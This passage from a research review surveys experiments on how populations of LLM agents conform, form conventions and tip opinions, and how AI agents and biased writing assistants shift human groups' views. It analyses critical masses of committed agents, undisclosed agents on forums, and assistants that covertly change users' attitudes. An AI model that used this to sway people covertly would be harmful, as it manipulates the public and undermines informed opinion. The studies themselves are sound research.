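Operators can make agents as stubborn as they like if they don't let the language model decide whether an agent changes its opinion. Akbar and colleagues stored each agent's opinion as a number outside the model and set a level of stubbornness for each agent. They could then recover that level from how the agent behaved in debate.

Telling a model what it thinks works less well. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, gave agents from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families starting opinions on contested topics, from complete disagreement to complete agreement, and had them post arguments to each other. Before each post, an agent saw its starting opinion again, along with some of its contacts' posts. The researchers then tested which update rules best predicted the opinions in the posts. One of the rules was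 Friedkin and Johnsen's, with an extra term:

$$z_i(t+1) = \lambda_{\text{avg}} \sum_j W_{ij}\,z_j(t) + \lambda_0\,z_i(0) + \lambda_b\,b$$

The extra term, $\lambda_b\,b$, pulls the agent towards an opinion $b$ that depends on the model and the topic, but not on the agent's starting opinion $z_i(0)$. The three weights $\lambda$ add up to 1. Including this term reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%.

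These agents can be persuaded, but they lean towards the model's own position. If an operator assigns them a different one, they may drift back. This could also undo some of the variety that personas create, because agents with different starting opinions would all drift towards the same $b$.

AI agents can also be strongly influenced by others. In the simulated discussions of *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, five agents running on one model debated for 20 rounds and gave others' opinions an average weight of over 80%.

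### Conventions in populations of agents

The best-known experiment on tipping among AI agents is a version of the naming game. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, randomly paired agents from a population of 24 copies of one model. Each agent in a pair picked a letter from a list of ten. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its last five interactions, and its instructions did not mention a larger group.

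All four models (three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) settled on a single letter, and all but the oldest did so within about 15 rounds. Some letters won far more often than others, even with models that showed no preference among the letters on their first move.

To find the cause, Ashery and colleagues cut the list to two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 first moves, statistically indistinguishable from half. After one interaction, agents nearly always kept a letter that had matched and dropped one that hadn't, so neither letter had an advantage yet. By the third interaction, M's share had risen to 56.3%.

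The agents had begun to treat mirror-image histories differently. An agent that failed first with M and then with Q went back to M 84.8% of the time, but one that failed first with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. Each extra choice of M puts another M into a partner's memory, so the small asymmetry grows until the population agrees on M. Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias.

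A collective bias complicates both the first and second premises. These agents appear to share no prior when tested one at a time before any interaction, yet the population reliably moves in one direction. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) extended the test to eleven pairs of words and four models, and found that interaction can amplify a preference, create one or reverse it. Llama populations nearly always converged on the same word in a pair, while GPT populations showed only mild effects. It is unclear how much of this would persist among people, whose replies would give the agents different memories.

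Ashery and colleagues then measured the critical mass, the share of committed agents needed to overturn a consensus. They filled every agent's memory with one letter and added committed agents that always produced the other. The critical mass ranged from 2% with Llama 3 to 67%, a majority, with Llama 2. A consensus was harder to overturn when it was on the letter that usually won in populations starting from scratch. With Llama 3.1, a consensus on the other letter collapsed without any committed agents.

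The 2% figure corresponds to one agent in a population of 48. The Llama 3 agents also remembered three interactions instead of five, so the two ends of the range are not strictly comparable. The committed agents followed a fixed script, so the experiment is evidence about the second premise only in that it measured how easily the *other* agents give way. It suggests that this can differ greatly between models and even between two letters.

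Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, mapped these differences for sets of words and letters with four small open models. They used a mean-field model of large populations and checked it against simulations. In populations of a DeepSeek model, a committed 3% could replace one emotion word with another, while the reverse change took more than 63%. For another pair, the figures were closer, at 21% and 29%. One change happened without any committed agents, and no number of committed agents could reverse it. They also found that intermediate conventions can lower the committed share needed for a change.

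How strongly a population of agents resists conversion depends on the word being promoted. People trying to convert the agents on a forum might therefore find it very easy or practically impossible. In some AI populations, committed agents break up a consensus without replacing it.

### Following the majority

Agents might conform less if they had no score to improve. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) had agents choose between two meaningless options. The agents started with random choices. Then, one at a time, they saw all the others' choices and chose again. They had no memory, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority.

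Nine of the ten GPT, Claude and Llama models fitted the formula above with no lean. GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes went against small majorities. More capable models followed the majority more strongly. At $\beta = 3.75$, which matches GPT-4 Turbo's results, an agent that sees a 60–40 split joins the larger side about 82% of the time, so a slight majority soon grows until all the agents agree.

For most models, $\beta$ falls as the group grows, and beyond a certain size consensus becomes very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues estimate this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement at 1,000, the largest group they tried.

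The study appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026. In Öz (2026), *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, De Marzo cautions that it shows a basic ingredient of cooperation, not that agents can work together on complex tasks. It also shows how strong conformity can be when agents have no reason to prefer either side. In a mixed network, a thousand such agents could turn a small lead into a large majority, but something else would have to create that lead.

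Agents also lean towards one side on real questions. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* repeated the procedure with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, in groups of 50 agents. When groups of Gemma 3 27B agents started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always moved to the first. When 90% of the agents started at the second, almost all groups stayed there. When the choice was between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", groups of the same model always returned to renewable energy, however large the initial majority for fossil fuels.

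Whether a group can stay on the side it leans against depends on both $\beta$ and the strength of its lean. At $\beta = 3$, the lean must be below about 0.43. More than 60% of the opinion pairs met this kind of condition for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. These percentages roughly indicate how often a large initial majority could keep such agents from returning to their prior.

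The researchers also added stubborn agents temporarily. On gender, 35 stubborn agents permanently changed the position of 50 others. On energy, 225 stubborn agents moved the 50 others only while the stubborn agents were present. Gemma is therefore easy to convert permanently on gender and very hard to convert permanently on energy, so "stubborn" and "conformist" describe a model on a particular question, just as a prior does.

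This design probably exaggerates conformity because agents saw everyone's opinion except their own previous one, so they could not stick to a position they had taken earlier.

### Starting from yes or no

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, told Gemini 1.5 Flash that it had answered yes or no to a question and what percentage of its ten peers had answered the opposite, then asked for a final answer. As the percentage of opposing peers increased, the probability of switching followed an S-shaped curve, low at first and then rising steeply. The table shows the percentage at which the model switched half the time on questions about green energy.

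| What the question asks about | Switching from yes to no | Switching from no to yes | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 85% | 63% | 74% |
| Beliefs | 69% | 68% | 69% |
| Attitudes | 63% | 93% | 78% |
| Opinions | 80% | 62% | 71% |
| Intentions | 77% | 84% | 80% |

The averages measure how strongly the model kept to its earlier answer, whether yes or no, and they vary fairly little. The gap between the two directions is larger, and it looks much like a lean towards yes for values and opinions and towards no for attitudes and intentions.

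Mehdizadeh and Hilbert connect the models' resistance to answering yes with negativity bias, people's tendency to give more weight to negative information. A simpler explanation may be that developers often train models to deny having feelings or plans of their own, and the questions about attitudes and intentions were whether the model had positive feelings or intended to support something.

A bias of this size can keep a majority from converting the whole minority. In a network of 100 agents, all connected to one another, 80 started at yes and 20 at no on a question about feelings, and none of the ten runs ended in consensus. When 80 started at no, they converted the other 20 every time.

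GPT-4o mini was much easier to sway than Gemini. It switched when only 40% to 50% of its peers disagreed, so even a minority could convert it, which goes beyond ordinary conformity. A network of such agents would be unstable whatever opinion its members agreed on.

Agents that resist arguments can still follow a majority. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) had 100 agents debate in pairs whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts are replaced. Agents on a small Llama model changed their opinions readily. Agents on a small Gemma model almost never did, and a 90–10 split was unchanged after 100 rounds. When the researchers also showed agents how opinions were distributed among their contacts, Gemma agents began to change sides, usually when most of their contacts held the other view. Testing Gemma only in one-to-one debates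 would have made it seem more resistant to changing its opinion than it was.

### Current models

Most of these experiments used models that are now at least one generation old. The best evidence on current models comes from *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026), which tested GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 4 Argon and 3.8 Flash.

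Each model filled the blank in a sentence 100 times to show which words it favoured. One sentence, for example, described a plain-looking soup as surprisingly ____. The model then chose between words, first alone and then after reading that one, two, five or ten other participants had all picked the word it chose less often. The table shows how much the share of that word rose, on average across the models, when ten others had picked it.

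| Word that the others picked, compared with the model's favourite | Rise in how often the model chose it |
|---|---|
| Another word the model often gave itself | 49 percentage points |
| A word it never gave, with nearly the same meaning | 30 points |
| A word it never gave, with a partly similar meaning | 24 points |
| A word it never gave, with a very different meaning | 0 points |

All six models followed this pattern. For words the models themselves often gave, the rise ranged from 33 points with Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Increasing the number of other participants from five to ten made little difference.

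Current models therefore switch easily between answers they find plausible but hardly ever to one that seems clearly wrong. This helps explain why the other results differ. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), models almost never followed a unanimous wrong majority on a perceptual question like Asch's unless the researchers named the experiment, and the two Llama models did not follow it even then. That question had one obvious answer, while De Marzo's options were meaningless and equally good. Political opinions probably fall between these two cases, but choosing a word for a soup is a poor test of how firmly models hold them.

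In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) placed 36 agents in a network and asked them to agree on red or blue. Half earned £0.20 for a consensus on red and £0.15 for one on blue, and the other half earned the reverse. Nobody earned anything without a consensus. Groups of ChatGPT 5.6-sol agents succeeded in 129 of 180 games, while groups on six older open models succeeded in only 165 of 2,160. The comparison isn't exact because the open models also played under other conditions, but the gap is very large. The newer model kept its preferred colour for less time when most of its neighbours had chosen the other, and it followed majorities more closely. When agents are paid to agree, at least this recent model behaves more like a conformist than a committed agent.

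In a mixed network, whether an agent holds its position also depends on who disagrees with it. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open models wrong answers from seven unanimous peers. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the peers were unlabelled, 17.4% when they were labelled as AI assistants and 11.8% when they were labelled as people. Only the increase for AI assistants was statistically significant. People may therefore be slightly less able than other agents to change an agent's position. Asking the models to reason first cut the rate for unlabelled peers to 6.7%, so experiments run with reasoning switched off, as it was for several models in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, may overstate how readily agents give way once deployed.

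### When people would convert the agents

AI agents are most likely to hold their position when an operator enforces it, for instance with a program that rejects any post that departs from it. They could also plausibly hold it without instructions on questions where the model has a very strong lean or treats one answer as clearly correct. A shared false belief could therefore be quite persistent, since the agents would treat people's correct answer as implausible.

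The way operators build an agent can make it act committed to a position even if its model is easy to persuade. An agent that posts without reading the replies can't be persuaded by them. An agent whose memory is wiped after each discussion may be persuaded in one, but it will start the next from its prior again. To readers who see many of its discussions, it looks like it has a strong, persistent lean. The experiments above did not test either kind of agent.

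Agents are most likely to adopt the position of a human majority when they can see it, remember it and find it plausible. Many disputes about wording and local policy meet these conditions. None of the experiments in this section had people and agents influencing each other, so this prediction is extrapolated from how agents treat other agents and invented peers.

The same agents may abandon their position in one debate and keep it in another. Suppose a fifth of the members of the cycle-lane forum are agents with $\beta = 3$ and a lean of 0.4 towards the lane. If all the people firmly oppose it, each agent soon supports the lane less than 3% of the time. If people are evenly split, each agent supports it about 97% of the time, and overall support on the forum rises to 59%. Agents like these are bad at overturning a consensus, which the argument depends on their doing. They have far more influence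 on new questions, before people have reached a consensus.

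## Experiments with people and AI agents in one group

Chen and colleagues' tangram game tests how much AI agents influence people on a new question, because the participants started with no shared description of the figure. It is also the most direct evidence so far on how the share of AI agents in a group affects what its human members end up saying.

### Agreement in the tangram game

The table shows the average similarity between the descriptions in the last of the 40 rounds, on a scale where 1 means identical. It also shows the share of compared pairs that included an agent.

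| AI agents among the 24 members | Average similarity | Compared with people alone | Pairs of a person and an agent | Pairs of two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.695 | – | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.751 | +8% | 23% | 1% |
| 8 | 0.534 | −23% | 46% | 10% |
| 12 | 0.594 | −15% | 52% | 24% |
| 18 | 0.725 | +4% | 39% | 55% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a few agents help people agree on a human description, a moderate number compete with the people and disrupt agreement, and a large number lead the people to adopt the agents' way of describing the figure.

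Part of this pattern could come from the changing mix of pairs. Suppose that people and agents had no effect on each other, and that in every group pairs of people scored 0.7 for agreement, pairs of agents 0.8, and mixed pairs 0.4. Average agreement would then be 0.63 with 3 agents, 0.57 with 8, 0.57 with 12 and 0.64 with 18. It would fall and recover because mixed pairs are most common when the group is evenly divided. The recovery with 18 agents is particularly hard to interpret, since more than half of the pairs consist of two agents and only 5% of two people. The rise with three agents is harder to explain by the mix of pairs.

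Each row also describes a single group. The differences are statistically significant across participants, but members of a group influence each other, so the 24 members of one session are closer to one independent observation than to 24. Another group with eight agents might have reached much higher or lower agreement.

### A few helpful agents

Earlier experiments with much simpler bots make it more plausible that three agents could help. Shirado and Christakis (2017) found in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* that bots that behaved partly at random helped people coordinate. In *Simple autonomous agents can enhance creative semantic discovery by human groups*, Ueshima, Jones and Christakis (2024) put 1,875 people into networks of 15 that searched for words, and sometimes added two bots. When the task was fairly easy, groups did better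 with bots that passed on the most similar of their neighbours' words. The two bots made up 12% of a 17-member group, almost the same share as three agents among 24.

Bots can also change a group without expressing any position. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), 1,024 people played a game in which they could contribute to a common good. When bots intervened in people's choice of partners, the rate of cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4%.

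None of these bots had a learned bias to spread. Chen and colleagues' agents did, but when there were only three of them, they moved further towards the people's starting descriptions (0.82 on a measure of distance) than the people moved towards theirs (0.58). The difference was not statistically significant with so few agents, but it is what we would expect from agents that follow the majority. Such agents could speed up agreement by repeating what the people already favoured.

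### How far the people moved

In groups with eight or more agents, the people moved significantly further towards the agents' starting descriptions than the agents moved towards the people's. Some of this asymmetry is unsurprising, because the agents started with similar descriptions while the people's varied, so the agents had no single human description to adopt.

The content of the descriptions is better evidence that people changed. Chen and colleagues had a language model rate how much each description in the last five rounds compared the figure to something real, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the group with three agents, the average was 0.80, and typical words were "rabbit" and "sit". In the group with 18 agents, the average was 0.05, and typical words were "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical".

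Agents wrote three quarters of the descriptions in the second group, so the average would have fallen even if no person had changed. But if all six people had kept seeing rabbits and scoring 0.8, the average would have been at least 0.2. The average for describing an action, such as sitting or running, was zero. So most of the six people, and perhaps all of them, had stopped writing the kind of description that people preferred in the other group.

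In a questionnaire after the game, people in the group with 18 agents agreed less with their group's final description than people in the group with three agents did. The game paid people for writing similar descriptions, so they could gain by writing about triangles while still thinking that the figure looked like a rabbit.

### Words before ideas

Chen and colleagues also tried to measure whose words lasted. They took every word that appeared in each of the last five rounds, went back to the round where it first appeared, and counted how often people and agents used it over three rounds. They then adjusted the counts for the numbers of people and agents.

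With eight agents, the agents' score was 60.7%. Chen and colleagues describe this as the share of the final words that the agents contributed, but by their formula a score of 50% means that a person and an agent had equal influence. The agents' score therefore means that the average agent used the surviving words about one and a half times as often as the average person when those words were new. Without the adjustment for the numbers of people and agents, agents would account for roughly 44% of the early uses, which is more than their one-third share of the group but not a majority.

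Grouping descriptions with related meanings gives a similar score for ideas. Chen and colleagues report the ratio of the agents' influence on ideas to their influence on words. These ratios imply that the agents' score for ideas was about 36% with eight agents, between 75% and 98% with twelve, and 100% with 18. An agent therefore had less influence on ideas than a person did when agents were a third of the group, but much more when they were half.

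This jump is the closest thing to a tipping point in the experiment, but the score weakens this evidence because it also counts what the agents wrote. An idea that the agents kept repeating to the end counts as having survived even if no person took it up.

### What gave the agents influence

Chen and colleagues estimated how much each member drew partners towards their own description. They found no significant difference between people and agents at any AI share, although a few agents stood out in the groups with 12 and 18 agents. The agents seem to have been influential collectively because their descriptions were similar. A person whose successive partners described a rabbit, a dancer and a teapot had no consistent description to move towards, whereas the agents all described much the same arrangement of triangles.

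The agents also changed less than people did. In the first 20 rounds, people adopted more of their partners' language than agents did. In the last 20, both became more settled, but people's behaviour changed more than twice as much as the agents' did.

Chen and colleagues ran three more groups with eight agents and 16 people to test whether persistence caused the influence. They told the agents in one group to imitate their partners and those in another to keep their own wording as far as possible. The agents in the third group ran on a smaller model. A ratio above 1 in the table means that agents influenced ideas more than words.

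| Eight agents | Average similarity | Ratio of influence on ideas to influence on words |
|---|---|---|
| No extra instruction | 0.534 | 0.60 |
| Told to imitate partners | No significant change | 0.34 |
| Told to keep their own wording | 0.483 | 1.30 |
| Smaller model | 0.725 | 0.46 |

The smaller model had trouble describing the figure consistently from round to round, and the people agreed more easily. A shared prior may therefore matter little if the agents can't express it reliably. Current models are much more capable than the two in the experiment, so they may well be more consistent.

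The persistent agents are the closest this experiment comes to a committed minority. They made up a third of the group, more than the roughly 25% needed to replace a name in Centola's experiment, yet agreement got worse. Their ratio more than doubled, but a fall in their influence on words would also raise it, so the increase does not prove that they won the people over.

These agents may have failed to produce a consensus for several reasons. Their instructions allowed small changes, so they were less rigid than Centola's confederates. A sentence can also vary in many more ways than a name. The payment may matter most, because Centola's participants gained only if the names matched exactly, while Chen and colleagues paid from −1 to +2 yuan a round depending on similarity. Someone who wrote "a rabbit made of triangles" could earn something from both sides, and so had less reason to choose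 between them.

### Reluctance to copy an AI

Chen and colleagues told participants that any partner might be a person or an AI. After the game, each participant reviewed nine of their exchanges, guessed whether the partner in each was a person or an AI, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to adopt that partner's description.

People were less willing when they thought that the partner was an AI. The difference was 0.46 points after controlling for the description's length, its similarity to the person's own and its closeness to the group's average. Each standard deviation closer to the group's average made people 0.23 points more willing, so a description that was typical enough of the group could overcome the reluctance. As the number of agents grows, their descriptions make up more of the average, so this effect increasingly favours them.

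In the group with 18 agents, people were 0.88 points *more* willing to adopt a description if they thought it came from an AI. But this result rests on six people and at most 54 ratings, so it is only weak evidence that reluctance to adopt an AI's description fades among many agents.

The ratings also can't show that the AI label caused the reluctance. Disliking a stiff list of shapes may lead someone to guess that an AI wrote it. Experiments that tell people what their partner is avoid this problem. *Human-agent coordination in a group formation game* describes an experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player can gain at the other's expense. They cooperated less if they were told that the other player was an agent. This supports the idea that people are reluctant towards AI partners, although refusing to cooperate with an agent is different from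 refusing to copy its words.

If the reluctance is real, it lowers the agents' effective share as long as people can recognize them. Chen and colleagues argue that hiding an agent's identity removes this protection, so disclosure rules could affect whether opinion tips.

### What the tangram game did not test

The groups began without a convention, so the agents never had to overturn one. People who had spent 20 rounds agreeing on "a sitting rabbit" would have lost money by switching to triangles before others did. The experiment is evidence about who shapes a new convention, but the critical mass for replacing an old one could be much higher.

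The groups also had no friends, followers or separate communities, so anyone could meet anyone else. Both models came from the Qwen family, and all the groups described the same figure. Chen and colleagues expect other model families to behave similarly because they are trained in similar ways, but they accept that the shares at which agreement falls and recovers may depend on the model.

The participants came from Chinese universities and wrote in English. The researchers screened them for English writing ability, but people writing in a second language may be more willing to borrow phrases from a fluent partner. If so, the agents would have had less influence on native speakers.

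### A factual question on a grid

Gaubert and colleagues asked whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease, a question on which people can have reasons for their views. They filled a five-by-five grid with statements. Most in the upper half answered yes and most in the lower half answered no, with a slight majority for yes overall. In each of eight rounds, a new participant took over each square, read three to five statements from that square and its neighbours, chose the one they thought the group would most likely agree with, and rewrote it.

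One grid contained only people, another had equal numbers of people and Grok-4-Fast agents, and 21 other runs used only agents. The researchers measured polarization as the variance of the statements, each of which a language model had coded as −1, 0 or +1. The final variance was 0.45 among people, 0.36 on average among agents and 0.20 in the mixed grid. Statements against the claim disappeared from the mixed grid.

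There are good reasons not to call this result tipping, even though it looks like a minority view collapsing in a mixed network. The people-only and mixed grids each ran once. The confidence interval for the agents-only average implies that individual runs typically differed from that average by about 0.3, which is more than the gap between the people-only and mixed grids. Yes also led from the start, so we can't tell whether the agents' prior contributed to its success.

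Neighbouring statements were also more alike in the mixed grid, where the correlation between a square and its neighbours was 0.61, compared with 0.13 among people. Gaubert and colleagues interpret this as agreement between neighbours, but it can also reflect clusters that disagree with each other. The mixed grid may have had much local consensus but only partial consensus overall.

The task also encouraged agreement, because participants had to judge what the group would accept. When Gaubert and colleagues instead asked agents for their own opinion, polarization ended at 0.57 rather than 0.36. Each person took part for only one round, so nobody could be persuaded over time or hold out against the others. The experiment is therefore closer to the spread of a rumour than to a debate among people with settled views.

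### One person and three agents

A tipping point requires people to respond more than proportionally as the number of opponents grows. *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026) provides a rough test of this. In the study, 127 people in Britain and the United States each chatted with three GPT-4o agents about a question of fact, such as whether koalas belong to the bear family, and a question of values, such as whether customers must always tip.

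Before the chat and after each of its four rounds, people gave their opinion on a scale from −50 to +50. Some faced three agents that all opposed them. Others faced one opponent and two supporters. A third set of people also started with one opponent and two supporters, but one supporter changed sides in round three and the other in round four, so that a minority view appeared to spread. The table shows how many people switched sides at least once, even if they later switched back.

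| Agents opposing the person | Factual statement | Question of values |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 26% | 9% |
| One, then two, then all three | 37% | 9% |
| All three | 46% | 12% |

On factual statements, three opponents produced less than twice as many switches as one. If each opponent had added the same amount, three would have produced three times as many. The response could have been more than proportional only if more than about 15% of people would have switched with no opponent. The experiment gives no sign of a threshold, but it can't rule one out, because it had no comparison group without opponents and the differences between the rows were not statistically significant.

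The number of opponents made almost no difference on questions of values. This fits the suspicion that people's values are harder to tip than their choice of a name.

Three agents that all opposed a person's view caused larger changes of opinion on factual statements, but in different directions. About 24% of people moved only towards the agents, 17% moved only away from them, and the rest moved in both directions. In a network of people and AI agents, these movements would partly cancel out, so measuring only the size of each change would exaggerate how far the agents could shift the average opinion.

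Some people resisted because the agents agreed with one another too closely. One participant wrote that the chat "looked coordinated or scripted". A shorter paper on the same experiment, *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), reports that people who suspected coordination often became more attached to their original view. Some also dismissed the agents that supported them as "yes-men" and thought the one agent that opposed them was more independent.

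This is the best evidence in these experiments against the premise that people respond to agents much as they do to people. If forum readers react the same way, adding agents may have little effect. But the agents in this experiment posted together in a small chat, where people could easily notice the repetition. It would be much harder to notice on a large forum, where someone reads one agent's post today and another's next week.

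Watching a view spread made people more confident than facing a single constant opponent did, at least on factual statements by the end of the chat. Lee and Lee suggest that people may take growing agreement for growing evidence. Watching a view spread did not change people's opinions more than facing three united opponents did, though the spreading view had only one supporter for half of the chat.

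### Agents as early adopters

Agents could also affect a group through their adoption threshold, the share of an individual's contacts who must hold a position before the individual adopts it. In choice experiments designed for people, language models have tended to show lower thresholds than people, and simulations based on the models' answers predict that new behaviour will spread faster and further.

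Suppose a forum has 70 people and 30 AI agents, and ten of the people start using a new term. The other 60 people will adopt it once 40% of members use it. If the agents also wait for 40%, the term doesn't spread. If the agents adopt it at 10%, they bring the total to 40%, and the other 60 people follow.

The agents in this example need no shared prior and no commitment. They would do the same for any term that ten people promoted, so they make the network easier to tip but don't determine which way it tips. Conformists, by contrast, wait for a majority. Real agents may be early adopters of some things and conformists about others. People and models answered the choice experiments separately, so it is still unknown whether people would follow a trend among agents the way the simulations assume.

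### Tipping, gradual change or breakdown

The experiments differ so much in design that their results are hard to compare directly. The table shows what each one suggests about its human participants.

| Experiment | Share of AI agents | Effect on people | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, few agents | 12.5% | Agreed slightly more, on a human description | Help with coordination |
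| Chen and colleagues, one third | 33% | Moved towards the agents without reaching agreement | Breakdown of agreement |
| Chen and colleagues, half or more | 50% to 75% | Moved towards the agents, whose ideas came to dominate | Possible tipping, but too few groups to tell |
| Gaubert and colleagues | 50% | One side of the question disappeared | Faster agreement, in a single run |
| Lee and Lee, facts | Three agents to one person | Larger changes of opinion, in both directions | Gradual change without a visible threshold |
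| Lee and Lee, values | Three agents to one person | Little change | None |

A breakdown of agreement can be an early stage of tipping, since a group halfway from one convention to another will look divided. Change can also be very slow just above a critical mass, so the group with eight agents might have settled on triangles after 100 rounds. Some evidence points against this. Across Chen and colleagues' groups, people adopted less of their partners' language in the last 20 rounds and kept more of their own, so they seemed to be settling into their habits while the group was still divided.

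A direct test would let people form a convention before adding agents with a different prior. It would compare shares of agents spaced more closely than 12.5% and 33%, and judge success by the people's descriptions alone. Ten groups of 24 at each of five shares between 10% and 40% would need about 900 people, roughly seven times as many as Chen and colleagues recruited. Half of the groups could use agents that follow a fixed script and the other half ordinary agents, to separate the effect of the agents' number from that of their persistence.

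## One AI model advising many people

A forum can come to share an AI model's view even if it has no AI members. If most people in the cycle-lane forum privately ask the same assistant about the lane, its answers may push them all in the same direction, and they will then present that view in the debate as their own.

### A constant outside pull

Suppose that in each round, everyone moves a fraction $a$ of the way to the assistant's position $c$ and otherwise averages over their contacts:

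$$x_i(t+1) = a\,c + (1-a)\sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

A person's contacts are never further from $c$ than the most distant person in the network. After each round, the largest distance from $c$ is therefore at most $1-a$ times the previous one. So everyone converges to $c$ for any positive $a$, whatever the network looks like.

When everyone starts at the same opinion, this is DeGroot's averaging rule with $a$ in place of the committed share $p$. An assistant that supplies 5% of the influence on each person moves the forum exactly as fast as committed agents that make up 5% of its members. If only half of the people consult it, its average pull is half as strong, but it still shifts the others' opinions through their contacts.

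The result changes if people stay attached to their first view. Let each person give that view a weight of $b$, and let everyone start at 0. Opinion stops moving when $x^* = ac + (1-a-b)\,x^*$, so

$$x^* = \frac{a}{a+b}\,c$$

If $a$ is 5% and $b$ is 20%, people move a fifth of the way to the assistant's position and stop. If $b$ is also 5%, they move halfway.

Out, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model*, proved an equivalent formula for networks in which everyone has the same number of contacts. They had newspapers and television in mind, but the same mathematics applies to an assistant. They also studied what happens over several periods when people start each period with the opinion they held at the end of the last, which removes the limit on how far the assistant can move them. In the example with a 20% attachment, each period closes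 another fifth of the remaining gap, and people pass the halfway point in the fourth period. An assistant's long-run influence therefore depends on whether people stay attached to their original opinions or only to their most recent ones.

### Why counting members doesn't help

A critical mass of 25% means 25% of a group's members. The assistant advises people on this forum without having an account, so a moderator who counted AI accounts would find none, however strongly the assistant influenced people.

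Opinion can still tip once the assistant's share of what people hear passes a threshold. If people follow the majority of the last three positions they heard, some of which come from the assistant, the balance equation is the same as for committed agents, so the assistant's position takes over once its share exceeds 11.1%.

Private advice from an AI can also influence people who are reluctant to copy one. Someone who distrusts AI accounts may still listen to a neighbour who repeats an assistant's argument.

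The effect on the population depends mainly on whether the advice pushes different people in the same direction. Suppose 10,000 people each consult a different human adviser, and each conversation typically shifts a person's opinion by 5 points on a 100-point scale, in either direction. If the advisers' leanings are independent, the shifts nearly cancel and the average opinion typically moves by 0.05 points. If the leanings have a correlation of 0.3, it typically moves by 2.7 points. If everyone consults one model that pushes them all the same way, it moves by the full 5. Even a weak push in a shared direction can decide a close vote. Mor Naaman, who studies biased writing assistants, told Science News that swaying only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania might change an election's outcome (*AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*).

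People who consult different models may still get similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for forecasts on 568 questions from the prediction website Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. All three also overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points. Some of the correlation must come from surprising events, which produce similar errors in every forecaster who failed to foresee them.

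Spiro then tested whether the models had influenced people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. After accounting for movement towards the true outcome, the human forecasts had closed 2.3% of their gap to the models' forecasts. This is close to a direct estimate of $a$, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7% to 7.3%, so the true pull could be zero or quite strong. The test was also unlikely to detect influence, because it could use forecasts from as early as February 2023, when few people had much experience with ChatGPT, and because the forecasters were far more accurate than the models.

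### Writing with a biased assistant

Experiments give clearer evidence that biased assistants change people's opinions. In an early experiment, described in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to favour one side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that these people were twice as likely as people without an assistant to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. They were also more likely to favour the assistant's side in a survey afterwards.

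Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up with two more experiments in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Some received autocomplete suggestions in favour of testing, and others read a list of the same arguments before they wrote. The suggestions moved attitudes almost half a point in favour of testing on a five-point scale, or about an eighth of the scale's range. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that the list had a weaker effect, and that attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggestions.

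The second experiment measured the attitudes of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The attitudes of people who wrote with the assistant moved towards its side, while those of people without an assistant did not. Telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference to this shift. Roughly three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

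It is unclear why this happens. People may adjust their attitudes to fit what they have written, or the suggested arguments may come to mind more easily. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people writing with an opinionated assistant spent less effort recalling their own ideas and more effort judging and developing the assistant's. This could explain how suggestions influence writers who reject them, since the suggestions still determine what they think about.

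Writing assistants can also affect people who never use them. If a biased assistant makes its users twice as likely to post in favour of the cycle lane, everyone else on the forum sees more support for it from human accounts.

### Talking to a model that takes a side

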